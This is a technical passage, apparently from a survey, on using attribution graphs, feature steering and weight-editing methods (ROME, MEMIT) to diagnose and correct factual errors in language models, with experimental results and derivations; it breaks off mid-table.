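Intervening on the original model is the main way to check the graph, but this test is weaker than it looks. The researchers usually hold the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer, then let the model run freely. Direct effects within the altered range are bound to agree with the graph, so only the knock-on effects in later layers test it. The researchers also tend to try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

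Broader tests gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, which is high enough to suggest which features to try. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the effects of the same small changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A steering experiment based on a graph is therefore more likely to go as planned when the features are close to the output.

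An attribution graph describes only one prompt, so the hardest question for repair is whether a diagnosis holds for others. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. The features were too specific, and they became more so as the transcoder grew. If someone changed the features behind one wrong answer, the model might therefore still get a reworded version of the question wrong. Hanna and colleagues say that no one yet knows how to combine several circuits into one account of a task. One possible way around this is to look for statistical patterns across many graphs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural differences between sound and faulty steps, on the hypothesis that errors produce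 recognisable patterns in the graphs.

### Transcoders that skip a step

Attribution graphs leave things out, and Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the graphs' features can also misrepresent how a model reaches its answer. The work appeared on the forum LessWrong and at the machine-learning conference ICML.

Their main evidence is a tiny network whose weights they set by hand, so they knew how it worked. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 (true) or −1 (false) and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Each of the four neurons in the first layer detects one way a pair can differ. For example, ReLU(a − b − 1) is positive only when a is +1 and b is −1. A single neuron in the second layer adds up their outputs and fires only if both pairs differ.

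A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly, and with enough sparsity pressure it used no second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final result. The corresponding graph would show a single step, but the real network cannot compute the answer without its second-layer neuron. Per-layer transcoders, which cannot write to later layers, recovered both steps.

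This happens because the training objective penalizes each active feature but adds little penalty when an active feature writes to more layers. The penalty applies to the combined length of everything the feature writes, so writing to $N$ layers incurs roughly $\sqrt{N}$ times the penalty of writing to one, whereas using $N$ separate features incurs $N$ times the penalty. A shortcut that gives the same reconstruction therefore incurs a smaller penalty than the true sequence of steps.

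For factual errors, the danger is clearest with two-hop questions. If the transcoder skips the bridge entity, the model will appear in the graph to have memorised the answer whole, and a researcher will look for the fault in the wrong place. This does not always happen. In the Dallas example, cross-layer transcoders did find the Texas features, and swapping them changed the answer as expected. Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a milder case. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, along with Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in layer 1, which makes the graph far easier to read but hides the interaction between the city and the country.

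The evidence from real language models is suggestive. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way showed no such imbalance. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the answer came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder.

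They also examined how Gemma completes a memorised passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Per-layer transcoders revealed features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar change worked on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested pure memorisation. They concede that without knowing the true mechanism, they cannot rule out that the cross-layer graph is right and the per-layer graph includes a step that the model does not perform.

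One reader of the post argued that faithfulness matters only if it affects predictions about unfamiliar inputs, and asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the toy network disagree. The authors liked the idea but held to a stricter standard, because two different methods of multiplication can agree on every input. For repair, the reader's standard is more useful, since a diagnosis should predict what an intervention will do on questions that nobody has traced yet. Another reader pointed out that one layer would be enough to compute the toy function, and thought the licence example might show only that the transcoder had missed one feature. The authors replied that the training objective encourages transcoders to miss intermediate features, and that they were working on more cases.

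Until the objective improves, they recommend comparing the two kinds of transcoder on the same prompt and cutting the connection between layers in the original model to see whether the behaviour depends on it. The fix they consider most promising is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. They had not tested this, but a reader who tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported little difference in how active features were distributed across layers.

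## Correcting an answer by steering features

Once an attribution graph shows which features contribute to a wrong answer, the simplest repair to try is changing those features while the model runs. If a few features push the model towards "Malaysian", suppressing them or amplifying those that push it towards "Ringgit" might change the answer. A failed attempt doesn't permanently change the model, so the experimenter can try again with other features or a different strength.

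### Choosing the features

An attribution graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B typically contains 600 to 5,000 features, and an experienced researcher may need about two hours to read it. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) replaces most of this reading with fixed rules. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the paper's program has a language model write a few prompts about the same concepts. It then records which words activate each feature and groups the features that respond alike. The program sorted 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight groups, including one for Texas and one that promotes the answer "Austin".

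A feature's activation doesn't show whether it affects the answer. OpenAI compared two ways of choosing 100 features to steer a misaligned model away from an unwanted behaviour. One ranked features by differences in activation and the other by differences in attribution, meaning their estimated effect on the output. The attribution ranking found more features that could steer the model, and their average effect was larger. The experiment tested behaviour, not facts, but it supports choosing features by their estimated effect.

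### Setting the strength

Every active feature writes in a fixed direction $d$, its decoder vector. To change its activation from $z$ to a new value $z'$ at token $i$ and layer $\ell$, the experimenter adds a multiple of that direction to the residual stream:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell} + \alpha\, d \qquad\quad \alpha = z' - z$$

Setting $z' = 0$ removes the feature's contribution, and setting $z' = 2z$ doubles it. A cross-layer feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so the addition takes place at each of those layers. Birardi and Paulo use $\alpha = Mz$, where $z$ is the activation on the prompt that the feature came from. They start with $M = -2$ to suppress a feature and $M = 20$ to amplify one.

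The strength needed depends on how far the wrong answer is ahead. If the final normalization stays fixed, the addition directly changes the gap between the right and wrong logits by

$$\alpha\, d \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

where each $u$ is the column of the output matrix for that token. Suppose "Malaysian" leads "Ringgit" by 1.5 and the dot product is 0.25 (both numbers are invented). Then $\alpha$ has to exceed 6, unless effects through later layers help. By the same arithmetic, any direction with a positive dot product will put "Ringgit" ahead of "Malaysian" if $\alpha$ is large enough, whether or not it has anything to do with currencies. At that strength, however, some third token may have overtaken both.

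An informal forum post gives an example of feature steering in Gemma 2 2B. The experimenter took the 4,697 features that were active on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" but not on the same prompt about Michael Batkin, an invented person, and added them to the Batkin prompt.

| Multiple of the Jordan activations | Probability of "basketball" | Most likely next word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | golf |
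| 1 | 8.7% | golf |
| 2 | 12.5% | basketball |
| 5 | 1.6% | course |
| 10 | 0.6% | course |

At twice the original activations, "basketball" narrowly became the most likely answer. At five times, the prediction no longer made sense. The experiment pushes the model towards a false answer, and the evidence comes from this one post. Removing all 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features as a control lowered it by 29 on average. Most of that drop therefore reflects general disruption, and the set probably includes many features that have little to do with Jordan.

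The useful range also varies between prompts. In an Arabic version of the experiment, the boost worked at the original activations but failed at twice that level. Birardi and Paulo's successful interventions clustered around $M = 2.4$ and $M = 6.9$, well below their default of 20. A repair tuned on one wording of a question may therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

### Choosing tokens and layers, and checking other prompts

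The experimenter also has to decide where to intervene. According to Geva and colleagues, the subject's attributes build up at its last token, and later attention heads carry one of them to the final position. Amplifying a Texas feature at "Dallas" therefore lets the model use it in later steps, whereas amplifying "Austin" at the final position mostly sets the answer directly. Birardi and Paulo let the model recompute its attention during the intervention, so the changed features can affect what later heads attend to. The graph was built with frozen attention, which may explain some of their failures.

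They tested the method by swapping one entity for another. In a question about Indiana, for example, they suppressed the features for Indiana and amplified those for Minnesota, then looked for "Saint Paul" in the output. Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states, 72.8% of swaps produced the intended capital. Randomly chosen features, matched in number and layer, produced it in 0.7% of swaps. Features chosen only for their influence in the graph produced it in 4.2%, so influence is not enough without knowing what the features represent. The method worked about as well for authors of books (77.8%) but less well for company founders (41.7%) and the first names of painters (18.9%).

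These rates count a pair as a success if any of many attempts worked. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of city, state and capital features, and searched for a better steering strength if the default failed. They did the same with the random features, so the comparison is fair, but someone repairing an unknown error wouldn't know which attempt to keep. Steering all three groups at once was the best choice in only 15% of pairs.

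In three of the four subject areas, random features often suppressed the original answer more than the chosen features did, but without steering the model towards any particular answer. A diagnosis is therefore supported only if steering produces the right answer, because even random features can suppress the wrong one. The swaps also rarely worked when the target was Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska. Birardi and Paulo suggest that Gemma already gives the capitals of these states a low probability, and often doesn't name them even without steering. If so, the method works worst on the facts that most need repair.

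The last step is to leave the intervention on and check whether it still works when the question is reworded, leaves unrelated answers unchanged, and corrects other errors of the same kind. If it helps with only one question, someone has to know in advance when to switch it on, and that person could simply supply the answer.

### The search for a corrected factual error

A search in late 2026, with three queries on arXiv and one on the general web, found no published case in which a graph-guided intervention turned a native factual error into the right answer. The search was far from exhaustive, so such a case may exist.

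Several studies come close to correcting a native error. Lindsey and colleagues turned one into a refusal by suppressing "known answer" features on the Karpathy question. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines attribution graphs with facts, but it starts from counterfactual edits made with MEMIT, which it uses to locate knowledge in the graph. The forum experimenter found that Gemma answered in Arabic that the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai, but did not try to correct this native error. Adding that prompt's features to a question about an invented tower raised the probability of "Dubai" from 2.8% to 7.5%, so steering can carry a wrong fact from one prompt to another as easily as a right one.

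The closest published corrections are of arithmetic errors. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* first tested whether graphs can reveal faulty steps in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers summarised each step's graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how strongly, and trained a classifier on them. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen faulty step higher than a randomly chosen sound one, which would be 50% by chance.

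| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| Logical expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics in words) | 70.2% | 62.6% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors, but the arithmetic result is less useful in practice than it looks because faulty steps are rare. To catch 95% of the faulty steps, the classifier would also flag 37% of the sound ones. Since only 1.2% of steps are faulty, about 97 of every 100 flagged steps would be sound. The signs of error were also specific to the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 45.8% on logical expressions, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together largely solved this problem, so one classifier can learn the different kinds of error, but it needs training examples of each.

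The researchers then corrected two mistakes. Given (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model worked out 5+9=14, then multiplied by 7 too early and got 105. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph pointed to a very active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and got the right answer, 147. In the other case, the model evaluated −(5+(4\*9)) as −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature led it to multiply 41 by −1 and answer −41.

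In both cases, the model made the mistake on its own and the graph helped to find a successful intervention. The researchers call this a proof of concept, not a general solution. For these two cases, they report no tests on held-out expressions and no comparison with random features. One fix reduced multiplication and the other increased it, so neither could stay on for every expression. The first feature is in the last layer, after which the model only turns the residual stream into logits, so suppressing it can only change the next token, in this case from "Multiply" to "Add". Tan and colleagues got the same kind of effect by replacing a single wrong token, without intervening inside the model.

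### Facts that change from year to year

A model may give an outdated answer even though it has also learned the newer one, because its training data contains many past answers to questions such as who the current US president is. In that case, the error is partly a failure of recall, and steering the model towards the right year might fix it.

Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, tried this with Gemma 2 2B. They built graphs for questions about sport, politics and culture that named a year between 2020 and 2024, and kept the features that appeared in every graph for a given year. This gave them about 40 features per year, and it is a simple way around the problem that a single graph describes only one prompt. Another 31 features were common to all five years. On questions that named 2020, reversing these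 31 lowered the model's score from 0.91 to 0.38, while reversing 31 random features lowered it only to 0.74, so the shared features do matter for recalling dated facts.

To steer towards a year, they set each of that year's features to

$$z' = 5\,(z + 1)$$

Without the added 1, an inactive feature would stay at zero however large the multiplier. They then asked questions that didn't name the year and measured how closely the answers matched those for the intended year. The score is F1, which runs from 0 (no match) to 1.

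| Intended year | No year in the question | Steered towards the year | Year named in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 2021 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 2023 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 2024 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Steering helped for all five years, but it closed only 18% to 59% of the gap between prompts that omit the year and prompts that name it. It made the intended year's answer more probable than the answer to the undated prompt for only two years, 2020 and 2023. The scores use the model's own answers as the standard because a small model may not have learned the correct ones. A higher score therefore shows that the model is answering for the right year, but the answer may still be factually wrong.

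Govindan and colleagues give several possible reasons for the weak effect. They changed the features at every token except the last two, and this may have put signals about the year in places where they don't normally occur. Some of the question's wording still pointed to the present, so the model received conflicting signals about time. Their method also changed how the model represents the year without changing how attention uses this information. Better targeting might solve some of these problems, but steering cannot help with events after the training data ends.

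Results on unrelated tasks were also mixed. Suppressing the features common to all years had no effect on mathematics or common-sense questions in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but had a large effect in Qwen3-4B.

### Steering without a graph

*Fusion Steering* (2025) tried to correct native factual errors, though without an attribution graph. It used 260 questions that the model had answered wrongly in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The best version of the method raised accuracy from 0% to 13.1%, or about 34 questions. It tuned the intervention separately for each prompt and each layer, so the result doesn't show that one correction would also work on a reworded question. Simhi and colleagues' one-sentence instruction corrected roughly a tenth to a half of the errors on known facts, but on different models and questions.

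*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of steering methods, tested ways to make Gemma-2-2B and 9B express a chosen concept in their output. Prompting again did best, and fine-tuning came second. Features from sparse autoencoders, the kind of dictionary that Ferrando and colleagues used, were not competitive. The paper's own method, which learns a single steering direction from weakly labelled examples, did much better than those features.

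The result for sparse autoencoders is in dispute. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can outperform simple baselines. Its tests covered two layers of Gemma-2-9B and used AxBench's rating scheme and labels from Stack Exchange forums. The earlier result may therefore have depended partly on how researchers chose and labelled the features. Neither comparison settles whether sparse autoencoders outperform the baselines at correcting facts, because a model can write about a concept in many acceptable ways, while a factual question usually has one right answer, such as a particular person or city.

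### Errors that can be detected but not corrected

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested steering on errors where the model seemed to contain the right information. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short medical cases, 144 of which physicians had judged to need urgent attention. The model identified 65 of the 144 (45.1%). Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, separated the hazardous cases from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%.

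They then tried to use this information to correct the 79 misses. They trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. During generation, they set the top 20 features to their average level in cases the model got right, and then to twice that level. They also calculated a steering vector at layer 23 by subtracting the average activation on missed hazards from the average on detected ones.

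| Intervention | Misses corrected (of 79) | Correct detections lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, either level | 0 | 0 |
| Steering vector, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

The best result corrected 24% of the misses. Even this figure may be too high, because the researchers calculated the vector from the same cases they tested it on, and they ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, the steering vector had a net gain of 10 cases, while the random direction had a net loss of 6. A second model, Steerling-8B, passes information through a layer of labelled medical concepts that a user can adjust. Changing the relevant concepts corrected 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than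 changing random concepts.

Steering the autoencoder features had no effect, but this is weak evidence against feature steering in general. The autoencoder was trained on only 400 cases and had about 1,455 active features per token, at least six times as many as Anthropic's transcoders. Changing 20 of them may have been too small an intervention to matter. Steering randomly chosen features had no effect either. The test would have been more informative if the researchers had raised the steering strength until at least some outputs changed. They also chose features by their association with hazards rather than by their influence on the answer, so they didn't test a diagnosis from an attribution graph.

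The gap between the information the model encoded and the answers it gave is also probably smaller than it looks. The scoring program searched for certain keywords and missed many valid warnings, such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better program, the model's measured detection rate rose from 45.1% to 72.9%, or about 40 more cases, so around half of the 79 supposed misses may not have been errors.

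Some of the probe's success may also come from the style of the text. A single physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those were hazardous. The other 200 were real messages from patients, and only 12 of those were hazardous. A classifier that only recognised which half a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 83%, though the probe did much better than that.

### Why detection doesn't give control

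Even with these reservations, a probe can succeed where steering fails. A probe needs only some pattern in the activations that goes along with the error, while steering needs a pattern that the rest of the model uses. Suppose the probe reads a direction $w$ in the activation vector $h$, and the next step of the computation reads a direction $r$. After steering along $w$, that next step receives

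$$r \cdot (h + \alpha w) = r \cdot h + \alpha\,(r \cdot w)$$

If $r$ and $w$ are at right angles, the last term is zero. The experimenter can then change the probe's score by any amount without changing the answer. The two directions can still carry the same information, because both may respond to a hazard in the prompt. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes its title from this distinction. In the medical study, the direction that separated hazardous from harmless cases had a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the one that separated detected hazards from missed ones. The information the model uses to recognise a hazard therefore overlaps only partly with what determines whether it gives a warning.

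A model may also store the same information in several places. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for their changes at layer 14, since the residual stream lets information bypass any one layer. Govindan and colleagues similarly explain why they could remove the model's information about the year more easily than replace it. Steering at several layers at once might overcome this, but there would be more settings to tune and more ways to disturb other answers.

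Factual errors are also harder to correct because a signal that an answer is wrong doesn't identify the right one. In the medical task, each case had two possible labels, so knowing that one was wrong was enough to choose the other. A question about a capital or a scientific paper has thousands of possible answers, and steering away from the wrong one leaves nearly all the others open. To steer towards the right answer, the experimenter must either know it already or find a signal for it in the model. The model can have such a signal only if it has stored the fact, as in the Malaysian currency example.

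The probe is still useful even if steering can't correct the model's answers. Basu and colleagues propose using it as a monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person, which requires only that its warnings be accurate. They also suggest that editing the model's weights may work where steering failed, because it can change how the model turns its knowledge into an answer. They didn't test this, but researchers had been rewriting individual facts in model weights for several years before attribution graphs existed.

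## Rewriting a fact in the weights with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

The best-known way to rewrite a single fact in a model's weights is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They first used causal tracing to find which part of a model matters for recalling facts, then derived a formula for rewriting one fact there. MEMIT (2022) extends the formula to thousands of facts, and AlphaEdit (2024) adds stricter protection for the model's other knowledge.

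### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs a prompt through the model three times. For example, the prompt might be "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenters record all its hidden states. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, which obscures the subject and lowers the probability of "Seattle". In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean value of one hidden state, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute everything after it. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, that state carries information the answer depends on.

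Two differences in the probability of the right object $o$ summarise the result:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o) \qquad\quad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring only the layer 15 state of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss. States in the last layers of the prompt's final token also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

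They then restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect, which they took to mean that the information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered as much as 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

A further experiment tested whether the MLPs help produce the recalled fact or only pass information along. Meng and colleagues again restored one hidden state at the subject's last token, but held the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer helped the model recall the fact, but restoring one in the higher layers still did. The model therefore seems to need the middle MLPs to turn a representation of the subject into facts about it. Meng and colleagues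 also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

The general pattern also appeared in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and with several types of noise, as long as the noise was strong enough. Individual facts did not always follow it. For "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive tokens were "Windows" and "Mitsubishi", not the last tokens of the names. In another case, no part of the person's name was decisive, and the model seemed to rely on the word "performing" to predict that the person played the piano. The most effective layer also varied between facts. Restoring the best layer for each fact brought back about 11 points on average, although some of this gain is bound to come from picking the highest of many noisy measurements.

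Meng and colleagues, like Geva and colleagues, used only facts that the model already completed correctly, so the averages are not direct evidence of where a wrong answer comes from. One could trace a wrong answer by measuring the probability of the wrong object instead, but ROME does not require this.

### Deriving the ROME edit

An MLP layer turns the residual stream into a list of neuron activations (6,400 in GPT-2 XL) and multiplies this list by its second weight matrix, $W$. Meng and colleagues treat the whole list as one key, $k$, and the layer's output, $Wk$, as its value, whereas Geva and colleagues treated each neuron as a separate key-value pair. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject and the value contains what the layer retrieves about it. To change a fact, ROME changes $W$ so that the subject's key, $k_*$, produces a new value, $v_*$.

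The first step is to obtain $k_*$. The activations at the subject's last token depend partly on the preceding text, so the experimenters place the subject after about 20 short random prefixes $x_j$ and average the results:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Without the prefixes, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The second step is to find $v_*$. No one knows in advance which vector means "is in Paris" to the later layers, so the experimenters search for one by gradient descent. They replace the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$ and adjust it to minimise

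$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}\left(o^* \mid x_j + p\right) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{z}(\cdot \mid p') \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\right)$$

where $p$ is the factual prompt and $P_z$ is the model's output with $z$ in place. The first term becomes small when the model gives the new object $o^*$ a high probability. The second uses a prompt $p'$ such as "Space Needle is a" and penalizes any change in the model's predictions there, so that the Space Needle remains a tower after it moves to Paris. The search takes at most 20 steps and does not alter any weights.

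The last step is to write the pair into the matrix. Suppose that training has already made $W$ the best least-squares fit between the layer's existing keys $K$ and their values $V$, which means that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. ROME looks for a matrix $W'$ that still fits these pairs as closely as possible but also satisfies the new one exactly:

$$\min_{W'} \left\| W'K - V \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

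The standard method for a constraint of this kind introduces a vector of multipliers, $\Lambda$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C = KK^\top$ leaves $(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. The edit and its multipliers are therefore

$$W' = W + \Lambda \left(C^{-1}k_*\right)^\top \qquad\quad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{\left(C^{-1}k_*\right)^\top k_*}$$

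where the second formula follows from substituting the first into $W'k_* = v_*$. The change is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name.

### What C protects

For any other key $k$, the same formula gives the side effect of the edit:

$$W'k - Wk = \left(v_* - Wk_*\right) \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

The edit shifts every key's output in the same direction as the output for the edited key $k_*$. The size of each shift is a fraction of the shift for $k_*$, and it depends on how much the key overlaps with $k_*$, as measured through $C^{-1}$. The fraction is 1 for $k_*$ itself and 0 for a key with no overlap.

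The matrix $C$ records how strongly the existing keys point in each direction. Multiplying $k_*$ by the inverse of $C$ shrinks its parts along heavily used directions, so the edit depends more on what is distinctive about the subject. This keeps the total squared change across the existing keys as small as possible while still storing the new fact. Nobody can list every key a trained model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from the activations at 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They needed to do this only once, because $C$ does not depend on the fact being edited.

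A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Let $W = C = I$, the identity matrix, with $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 1)$. The layer currently maps $(1, 0)$ to itself, so $\Lambda = (0, 1) - (1, 0) = (-1, 1)$ and

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix maps $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, as intended, and leaves the output for $(0, 1)$ unchanged. But a third key, $(0.6, 0.8)$, now produces $(0, 1.4)$ instead of $(0.6, 0.8)$. Its dot product with the edited key is 0.6, so its output changes by 0.6 times as much as the edited key's output. If the first output number represented support for "Paris" and the second support for "Rome", editing one landmark's location to Rome would have removed all of the third key's support for Paris.

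With $C = I$, the formula takes no account of the third key. Suppose instead that the layer's existing keys are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ once each and $(0.6, 0.8)$ nine times. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 4.24 & 4.32 \\ 4.32 & 6.76 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the outcome changes:

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after, with C = I | Output after, with the new C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
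| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |

The common key now barely changes, but the rare key $(0, 1)$, which was safe before, changes a lot. The protection works on average and favours keys that are frequent in the sample. Facts about obscure subjects may therefore be less protected, depending on how much their keys share with common ones.

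### The original results for ROME

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL, applying each edit separately to the original model. The percentages below are CounterFact's usual scores. The score for neighbouring subjects is how often the true object stayed more probable than the inserted one.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
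| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning with limits on each weight's change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

MEND uses a second network trained to turn a correction into a weight change. Knowledge Neurons alters the weights of individual neurons that seem to express a fact. Only ROME did well in all three columns. Its edits also gave the new object a large average lead over the old one, 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and 62.7 on paraphrases. On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9%, 99.1% and 78.9%.

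The advantage was smaller on zsRE. Meng and colleagues report that ROME gave the right answer to 99.8% of the edited questions and 88.1% of the paraphrases, compared with 99.6% and 82.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. A version of MEND trained on zsRE reached 99.3% on paraphrases.

Generated text showed successes and side effects that these scores don't capture. After an edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond, which suggests that it combined the new location with what it had learned about Scotland. After another edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with the restricted form of fine-tuning. They more often found the ROME text consistent with the new fact, but they also found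 it somewhat less fluent.

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to maintain a model. ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Editing a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris does not make it name the Space Needle as an iconic landmark of Paris, which takes a separate edit.

### Thousands of edits with MEMIT

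Repeating ROME for each new fact soon damages the model. In a test on GPT-J, ROME worked well for up to 10 edits but had begun to deteriorate by 32. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which writes many facts at once and spreads each one over several layers so that no single matrix has to change much.

Within one layer, MEMIT gives up ROME's strict constraint. It treats the old and new pairs as a single least-squares problem, with $K_0$ and $V_0$ for the existing keys and values and $K_1$ and $V_1$ for the new ones:

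$$\min_{\Delta} \left\| (W + \Delta)K_0 - V_0 \right\|^2 + \left\| (W + \Delta)K_1 - V_1 \right\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero, and using $WK_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top$ as before, gives

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left( C_0 + K_1K_1^\top \right)^{-1} \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1 \qquad C_0 = K_0K_0^\top$$

Here $R$ is the gap between what the layer should output for the new keys and what it outputs now. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, which combines preserving old associations with memorising new ones. ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts a compromise. For a single edit, MEMIT's change has the same direction as ROME's but is smaller by the factor

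$$\frac{k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*}{1 + k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*}$$

In the two-dimensional example with $C_0 = I$, this factor is one half, so the edited key produces $(0.5, 0.5)$, halfway between the old value and the new one. The side effect on the overlapping key is also halved.

The balance depends on $C_0$, which is a constant $\lambda$ multiplied by the average of $kk^\top$, estimated from 100,000 samples of text. In the experiments, a larger $\lambda$ preserved more of the model's original behaviour but made the edits less successful. The value used for GPT-J was $\lambda = 15{,}000$.

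To spread the edits, MEMIT needs a range of layers. Meng and colleagues traced 501 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and chose layers 3 to 8, where holding the MLPs to their corrupted outputs made the largest difference. For each new fact, they searched for a hidden state $z_i$ at the subject's last token in layer 8 that would make the model give the new object. They then edited the six layers from the bottom up. At layer $\ell$, the intended addition to the MLP's output is

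$$r_i^{\ell} = \frac{z_i - h_i^{L}}{L - \ell + 1}$$

where $L = 8$ and $h_i^{L}$ is the current state at layer 8. Layer 3 therefore aims to supply one sixth of the total change. The experimenters then run the partly edited model again, because a change at layer 3 affects the keys and states above it. Layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, layer 5 a quarter, and so on, so each layer contributes roughly a sixth. Layer 8 has to cover whatever the earlier layers failed to achieve.

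With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, the difference from earlier methods was large:

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
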